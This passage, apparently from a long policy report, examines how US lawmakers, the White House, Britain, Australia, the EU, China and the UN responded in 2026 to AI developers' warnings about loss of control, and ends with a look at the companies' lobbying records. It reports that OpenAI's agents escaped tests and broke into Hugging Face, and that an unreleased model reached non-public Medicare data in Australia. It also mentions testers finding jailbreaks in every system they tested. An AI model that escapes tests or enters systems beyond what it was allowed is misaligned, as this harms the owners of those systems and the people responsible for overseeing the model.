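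The senior Democrat on one committee did not believe Coxon's warning, telling Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and saying that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported the proposal for a special committee that followed the warning, because such a committee would save other members' staff the work of learning about AI.

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, citing the danger that AI could speed up its own development. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators without waiting for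 other companies. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said within hours that they agreed with him.

The companies have a serious case for coordination. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, it argued that a developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. Suppose four developers agreed to delay their next models by six months to test them. The delay might prevent a disaster, but it could also let them keep selling their old models at a higher price, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. The companies would therefore want legal protection before agreeing to a delay.

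President Trump answered on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He later called fears about AI a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Competition with China is a real argument against a purely American slowdown, which would not bind Chinese developers, but a weaker one against rules on incident reporting or shutdown, which need not slow companies much.

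Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyber attacks. On 15 September members of both parties raised worries about AI with Bessent at a House hearing (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). The House then had only a few working days before members went home to campaign, and Johnson had planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres.

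### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered the government that day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, attended but didn't sign.

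The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord isn't legally enforceable.

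The White House's case for the accord starts with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a line quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A voluntary accord can also take effect at once, while Congress had passed nothing and was about to leave. Nobody has settled how to test for loss of control, so a statute written that autumn might have locked in the wrong tests. The accord leaves room for later legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

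The day after Trump called the accord "morally binding", Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Anthropic's dropped pause pledge supports his point. So do the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, which officials also presented as a first step and Congress never wrote into law. The internal team and the board committee go beyond those commitments, but a company could abandon either one without breaking any law.

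The accord's text reflects the incidents more than the warnings about extinction. It requires companies to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The outside evaluator resembles Amodei's first proposal, but the accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down, which was the main purpose of his essay. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

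### Hawley's liability proposal

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted legal consequences instead. He chairs the Senate subcommittee that held a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He told the hearing that he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, MeriTalk reported, but he thought that either way the companies should answer for the damage their products did. He objected to "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us".

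Hawley accepted that AI needed new rules, but he opposed the plans he said the executives supported. "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations," he said, and he did not want the companies "colluding any further". An exemption would let a few very large competitors make agreements that are illegal in other industries. If those companies also wrote the safety rules, they could do so in their own favor. He had raised the same worry about regulatory capture in 2023, when senators discussed a new AI agency.

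He set out his alternative in the *Washington Post* the day before the hearing. His bill would:

- make a company liable for what its agents do if it designed them recklessly
- make users liable if they deploy an agent recklessly
- let prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents are capable of crimes and fails to create reasonable safeguards
- let prosecutors charge users who knowingly allow an agent to commit crimes, such as crashing systems or stealing data

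Hawley's comparison with manufacturers of faulty products suggests strict product liability, but the bill he described requires recklessness, which is much harder to prove. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's emergency department. Under strict product liability, the hospital would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Under ordinary negligence, it would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. To prove recklessness, it would usually have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

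Under a recklessness standard, a plaintiff could also use a developer's internal warnings to show that the company knew the risk. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, a plaintiff could cite warnings like these. That would give executives a reason to take warnings seriously, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down. A duty to test and report would reduce this problem because ignorance would no longer protect the company.

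Hawley's plan has the advantage that senators can support it without agreeing about the risk of extinction. It also requires no new agency or list of approved safeguards. Anthropic argued for a similar approach in 2024, when it asked for changes to California's SB 1047.

The plan's main weakness is that courts act after the harm is done. A large developer could compensate a hospital for a lost day, but it could not pay for damage to a whole country's banks and power grid, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to deter the worst outcomes. Hawley answered that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" while developing and training their models. That is probably true for ordinary failures like the July break-in, but it is less convincing for a company that thinks its rivals will win the market if it slows down.

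The other panel members disagreed, as they had before the warnings. Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China, though Ernst acknowledged concerns about AI. Democrat Andy Kim argued that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure and asked Congress to act faster. Chris Painter, who runs METR, a nonprofit that tests developers' models, explained that agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI. He asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards, and several senators supported him. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

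Hawley, Blumenthal, the White House and the companies all accepted that developers needed some outside check, but they disagreed about who should apply it. Hawley relied on courts and prosecutors, and Blumenthal wanted obligations that companies could not abandon. The White House trusted auditors the companies would work with and boards the companies would appoint. Amodei also wanted coordination, because an auditor can find a problem in one company without removing the pressure that company faces from competitors. Liability and coordination could work together if Congress allowed agreements on safety testing but not on prices or output. However, an agreed delay for testing would still restrict output for a while.

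### New York City and the states

On 5 October the New York City Council heard from former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Coxon testified that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, according to an Associated Press story published by KSAT.

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to estimate the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer added that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. Her reasoning is sound as a rule for what OpenAI should build, but a legislator deciding how much money and attention to give AI needs to know whether the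 risk is nearer 1 per cent or 20. Amodei gave a figure the year before, putting the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four.

The council was considering rules on disclosure, third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and giving whistleblowers a share of fines. Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and a role for local government. A city council has little power over companies that train their models elsewhere, so the hearing mattered more as publicity than as a way to control those companies.

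California already had SB 53, but an episode like the July break-in could fall outside both of its clauses on reporting loss of control. The first clause requires deaths or injuries, and none have been reported. The second, on deceptive models, has an exception for tests, and lawyers could argue over whether the exception covers agents that escaped during an evaluation of their hacking ability.

### Which events moved policymakers

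| Date | Event | Kind of event | What US policymakers did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Company statement | Bessent and Powell met bank chiefs that week |
| 11 June | Amazon's concerns about Fable 5 reach the White House | One company's private warning about another's product | Export controls the next day, lifted on 30 June |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | A Senate hearing and a clause in the accord, both in late September |
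| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Insider's warning | Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay on slowing down | Company statement | Trump rejected guardrails; the accord omitted a slowdown |
| 24 November | Axios reports fears among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | Insiders' warnings | Four senators demanded action |

The executive branch acted fastest on specific claims about hacking that officials could check and that companies had made at least partly in private. It made decisions on those claims within days. Coxon's warning received the loudest public response, but this was mostly statements and bills that had no prospect of passing before the election. The difference may have more to do with the audience than with the kind of warning, since Lutnick could restrict a model by letter, while a member of Congress needed a majority in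 both chambers.

The timing of events in September helps a little to separate the causes. Dozens of members had spoken by the morning of 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have prompted their statements. OpenAI's 9 September request for mandatory rules could have prompted some of them, but Solender's reporting links the reaction to Coxon and his colleagues.

The effect of Coxon's resignation is much harder to separate from that of the summer's incidents. His claim that developers might lose control was easier to believe because their agents had recently escaped from tests. Earlier warnings from staff had drawn a narrower response, which is consistent with the incidents having made the difference. But Coxon had also given up equity, current employees had supported him, and his post had spread unusually fast. Members of Congress were about to return from recess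 and face voters, and in an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. With so many changes in a few weeks, nobody can say how Congress would have reacted to either the resignation or the break-in alone.

### After the election

On 24 November, Axios reported that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic had described growing doubts about whether the companies could safely release future models. Some researchers thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

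Senators had responded by the next day, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". His main AI bill in June had focused on weapons, so his public position had expanded to cover the developers. His request resembles Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, though Kelly could have taken the idea from bank supervision or from other advocates. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the subject until the following year. Chris Van Hollen demanded action from Congress, and Sanders repeated his call for a pause.

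The Democrats' November victories will let them schedule hearings and votes from January. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, listed the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some members also wanted a kill switch. Liability was not on the list, though Hawley is one of the few Republicans who have asked for binding rules.

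The party had not settled whether a federal law should override state ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a national standard, and members who want to replace the states' laws may vote for a federal law only if it does so. A weak federal law that overrode California's could leave the state with less protection than it has now. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, was nevertheless more hopeful than a year earlier, because the public was paying attention and several states had passed laws.

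Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House had published in March. In that framework, according to the Associated Press's summary, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those aims deals with loss of control, so Democrats who followed Daniels's advice would still have to persuade Trump to accept the provisions Coxon and Amodei had asked for.

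## Comparison across governments and the United Nations

Governments outside the United States heard much the same warnings, but they have different institutions and interests. Several of them heard the warnings together on 23 September 2026, when Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Their replies differed widely, and some governments largely repeated what they had been saying for years. This suggests that developers' statements alone were not enough to change policymakers' positions.

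### Britain: early attention, no law

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street. Two weeks later he announced a summit on AI safety, which he held that November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models.

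Sunak also created the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests developers' models. Officials who can read its results depend less on what developers choose to disclose. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a newer model, up from minutes in an earlier one, but that they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the institute did not intend to recommend policy. The institute can therefore inform ministers without pressing them towards a decision.

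Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris. The new name suggested that Britain was losing interest in safety, but it is weak evidence of what Kyle believed, because he warned in a speech in Munich that it would be "catastrophic" if people could no longer oversee and control the most advanced AI, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

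Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By September 2025 the party had published neither a bill nor a consultation, City AM reported, and the institute still had no statutory powers. A year later, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, there was still no bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one that month. The government also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for emergencies.

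Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the relevant human authorities. In effect, the bill would ban any system capable of causing a loss of control. It was due a second reading on 13 November, but backbench bills rarely pass without government support.

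Ministers' language has changed more than the law. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI developers were warning governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them," he said, "because they are right." In the speech, published in full as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Miliband asked for rigorous testing, more visibility into what companies do, and stronger defences, but did not promise legislation.

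Senior politicians seldom credit developers so openly, so the speech is good evidence that the warnings affected Britain's stated position. Kariuki's statement for Britain at a Council meeting on AI in December 2024 had emphasised opportunities in its title, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. But the summer's break-ins also came between the two speeches and may have contributed to the change.

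On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary." He planned to amend a cyber security bill already before Parliament to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that a duty to report incidents might apply only to their victims.

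### Australia: a breach at home

A breach in Australia showed why it matters who has to report such incidents. On 18 June, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI said the model had not reached any personal health records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on the day of the Security Council meeting.

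A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, who had signed the company's letter against California's SB 1047 two years earlier. Kwon apologized and said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that Kwon also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. A reporting duty that covered only victims would not have revealed this breach, because the victim did not know about it.

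The Australian government said it was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome it. This was a small concession, since OpenAI had already promised to report faster and a law would apply to its competitors too. The companies also had other business with the committee, as they want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

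Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach in Australia. The committee could not easily check this claim. Australia was considering new rules because of a breach but still depended on the developers to learn whether there had been others.

### Dependence on American suppliers

Britain's testing institute is in a similar position, because it gets models before release only under voluntary agreements. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. That month the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

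By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked access for all foreign testing bodies, but the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

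Allied defence ministries have the same problem, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave them two reasons to worry. A supplier might refuse a lawful task, as the Pentagon feared, which is a reason to seek a contract like the Pentagon's. Washington might also force a supplier to change its terms, which is a reason to choose a domestic one. France's agreement with Mistral is consistent with the second worry, but France signed it in December 2025, before the dispute became public. Ministries rarely publish such contracts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the dispute has changed the terms allies ask for.

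### The European Union: a law already under way

The EU's AI Act exempts military AI because, according to its preamble, national security is each member state's own responsibility and international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. A developer that wanted European limits on military AI would have to persuade 27 national governments.

EU rules do cover loss of control. The AI Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" almost word for word, which is unusually clear evidence that wording passed from one forum to another. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice on how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the act. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer that signs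 must assess its model for each risk and decide, by criteria it has set in advance, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law.

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code and took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers. The first draft, in November 2024, already listed loss of control as a risk, so companies' comments on later drafts can't be why it was included. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the finished code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Because these decisions concerned the code as a whole, they are weak evidence of what each company said about loss of control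 during the drafting.

The EU passed a binding law while Britain, which had hosted the summit, did not. Timing may explain this better than how seriously each took the warnings. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, so European lawmakers could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating, whereas British ministers would have had to start a new one.

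### The Security Council hears the developers

The September briefing was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Jack Clark of Anthropic had briefed the Council at its first meeting on AI, in July 2023.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats. Amodei made three proposals, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

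- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments
- common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents

Amodei's list did not include mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, although he had lost Pentagon business over both and was addressing the UN body responsible for peace and security. Limits on those uses would have been much harder to present as something every country could support.

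Other speakers disputed parts of the companies' account. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour that summer. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents attacked, asked for more disclosure but objected to "fear-based narratives".

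Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His best argument was that "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", which The Indian Express quoted in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted countries to build their own expertise first and to use the UN for sharing best practices. Few governments can test a frontier model, so his argument is a reasonable objection to a global regulator, but it is weaker against common tests and incident notices, which would help governments gain the understanding he thought they lacked.

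France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, drew the opposite conclusion. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was more concerned with who would write the rules. She said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that others had shaped, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. She might therefore object to a common standard drafted by American companies.

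In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rise reflects the spread of the technology as well as the warnings about it.

### China: old positions and a new channel

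China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". On military AI, he called for caution to avoid an arms race and said humans must always make the final decision, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He also attacked "exclusive" technology blocs and attempts by major powers to monopolize AI, an apparent reference to the United States.

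The next day Xi Jinping told Trump that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman and Amodei's similar-sounding warnings in 2026 made this position easier to defend but can't have produced it, because China already held it in 2023. At the Council's first AI meeting that year, China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

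The timing of China's actions can mislead in the same way. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Revising a national framework takes longer than that, so the work almost certainly began before the essay appeared.

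China also has an interest in this debate. Its developers trail the leading American companies and release many models openly, so China would benefit from rules that restrain those companies and protect open models. Chinese officials could give the same speech out of a sincere fear of losing control of AI or a wish to slow down competitors.

The most concrete result was an agreement between the United States and China. Axios reported that on 25 September Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel resembles the notification system that Amodei had requested two days earlier, but the two governments had been discussing such a system before the briefing, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The July break-in is a more likely influence than the speech, since it gave both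 governments an example of an incident they would want to hear about quickly. The arrangement shows that the Trump administration would accept some international coordination on AI, as long as it didn't involve a UN regulator.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November, after negotiators argued through the night over a few words. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

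About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five others formally proposed treaty negotiations, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a new measure. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. The difference between the two results reflects the voting rules more than the number of governments in favor.

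Developers appear to have had little part in the debate over binding rules. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) names Guterres, the Pope and the Red Cross as supporters of such rules, and press accounts of the conference mention no AI company, though individual delegations may have cited one in their speeches. Most governments took their positions before any developer had published a red line on weapons.

Amodei's position would also be of limited help to treaty supporters. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Amodei's claim that current models are too unreliable supports the first ban but not the second, because a reliable weapon could still target people and he accepts that such weapons may one day be needed. A delegation opposed to a treaty could also quote him, since he supports partially autonomous weapons.

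Some observers and former military officials suggest that states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the three main opponents probably would not join.

### How far the cases can be compared

| Government or body | Attention | Evidence of belief | Stated position | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
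| Britain | Summit in 2023; its own testing institute | Miliband said the developers "are right" | Governments must act on the warnings | Institute without legal powers; no frontier AI law |
| European Union | Loss of control in the AI Act's preamble and the 2025 code | Little beyond the legal texts | Developers must assess loss of control | Binding law, with a voluntary code; military uses left out |
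| Australia | Hearing after a breach | Unclear; much of the criticism was about late notice | OpenAI's conduct was unacceptable | Taskforce; mandatory reporting under consideration in October |
| China | Speeches at the UN; talks with Trump | Unclear; similar language since 2023 | Human control, regulated companies, no exclusive blocs | New safety framework; dialogue with Washington |
| United States, at the UN | Sent the White House science adviser | Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" | No global governance | Incident channel with China |
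| Autonomous weapons conference | No developer in press accounts | Not applicable | About 100 states for binding rules; three major arms producers against | Two more years of talks |

Britain and Australia are the most similar pair. Both are American allies with parliamentary systems and Labour governments, and both want investment from American companies. Neither has a leading AI developer of its own, though Google DeepMind is based in London. The main difference is that an OpenAI model had broken into Australian government systems. The breach led to a public apology to Australia and a taskforce, but Australia had not yet gone further than Britain in law. By mid-October, both governments were considering rules on reporting incidents, and neither had adopted any.

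This comparison is imperfect because the Australian breach also affected Britain's response. Narayan cited it when he said a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". British ministers were also responding to widely reported break-ins at companies.

The other pairs differ in too many ways at once. The United States could lose a commercial and military lead by slowing down, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo has no such lead. France can call for global regulation knowing that Washington can veto any Council resolution that would create it. Public opinion also differs. In an August survey in Australia, before the Medicare breach became public, 44 per cent of people saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

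The developers also said different things to different audiences: a refusal to the Pentagon, requests to the Security Council for standards that every country could accept, and an apology to the Australian committee. A government may have seemed more receptive only because the request it received was easier to accept.

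## Lobbying records and company filings

A developer that asks for regulation in public may ask for something else in private meetings, and outsiders can check only part of what it says there. US law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise. Governments publish many of the submissions they receive, and companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks they face.

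### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and each spent more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $3.0 million | About $3.1 million |
| January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |
| July to September 2026 | $1.53 million | $2.11 million |

Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports the half-year figures from a Financial Times analysis, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives those for the latest quarter. Both companies initially spent little on lobbying. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Google still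 regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its lobbying cost about 0.01 per cent of that. It could have afforded to lobby for rules it barely cared about, so the spending is weak evidence of how strongly it holds any position.

The subjects the companies lobbied on are more informative than the totals they spent. In the third quarter, Anthropic listed AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls on chips, Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for information sharing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*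 (2026). Press accounts of the filings mention neither autonomous weapons nor military surveillance, though reporters covered only part of Anthropic's long list.

At his September hearing, Josh Hawley complained that executives wanted an exemption from competition law. The antitrust item in OpenAI's lobbying record shows that the company had been discussing some version of one with officials that quarter. But an exemption that lets rivals warn each other about an attack is much narrower than one that lets them agree to slow down.

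Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that AI companies' lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Lobbying filings can't confirm or refute her claim because they list the subjects a company lobbied on but not what it wanted, a limitation that Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out.

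### Money in elections

Developers and their investors have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. They mostly give to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate.

Leading the Future, the largest political committee on AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It supports candidates who want light national rules that override state laws. Meta has reportedly put $65 million into its own committees with similar aims.

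On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group led by two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democratic. The group backs candidates who favour transparency rules for developers, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong safeguards. Anthropic's gift was about three and a half times what it spent on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2026.

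The political committee Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had sponsored his state's law on frontier AI. Advertisements from the committee's network attacked him over the immigration work of Palantir, his former employer, rather than over AI safety. The result of such a race would be weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules.

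It is also unclear how much this money achieves. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, the model for these committees, owed its influence mostly to marketing, and that the evidence that it had swung elections was weak. But a reputation for swinging elections may be enough to affect legislation. A legislator who expects a $10 million campaign against her might drop a clause on audits before anyone spends any money, and disclosure forms would not record her decision.

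### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

The best-documented case of a developer requesting different things in public and in private comes from the European Union. In June 2023 *TIME* published documents it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. They included a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft.

Some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have covered models that could produce text or images people might mistake for human work. It thought a separate duty to label such content would be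 enough.

The argument about GPT-3 is reasonable, because using a model to decide which patients a hospital treats first creates a danger that using it to write birthday poems does not. But the hospital can't fix a flaw in a model that someone else trained, which is a reason to put some duties on the developer.

In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that gave "foundation models" a lighter set of duties instead of treating general-purpose models as inherently high risk. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents can't establish which company's request led to the outcome.

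Eight months after sending the paper, Altman asked US senators to require licenses for the most powerful models. Later in May, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI told *TIME* that the draft law had changed substantially since its paper, and that the company had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities.

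Altman wanted licences for models that did not yet exist, while the EU proposal would have burdened products OpenAI was already selling, so the company's positions are less contradictory than they seem. The White House commitments of July 2023 also exempted existing models. A company could take this position because it sincerely feared future systems, or because it wanted credit for supporting regulation while delaying the expense of complying.

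### Submissions to the AI Action Plan

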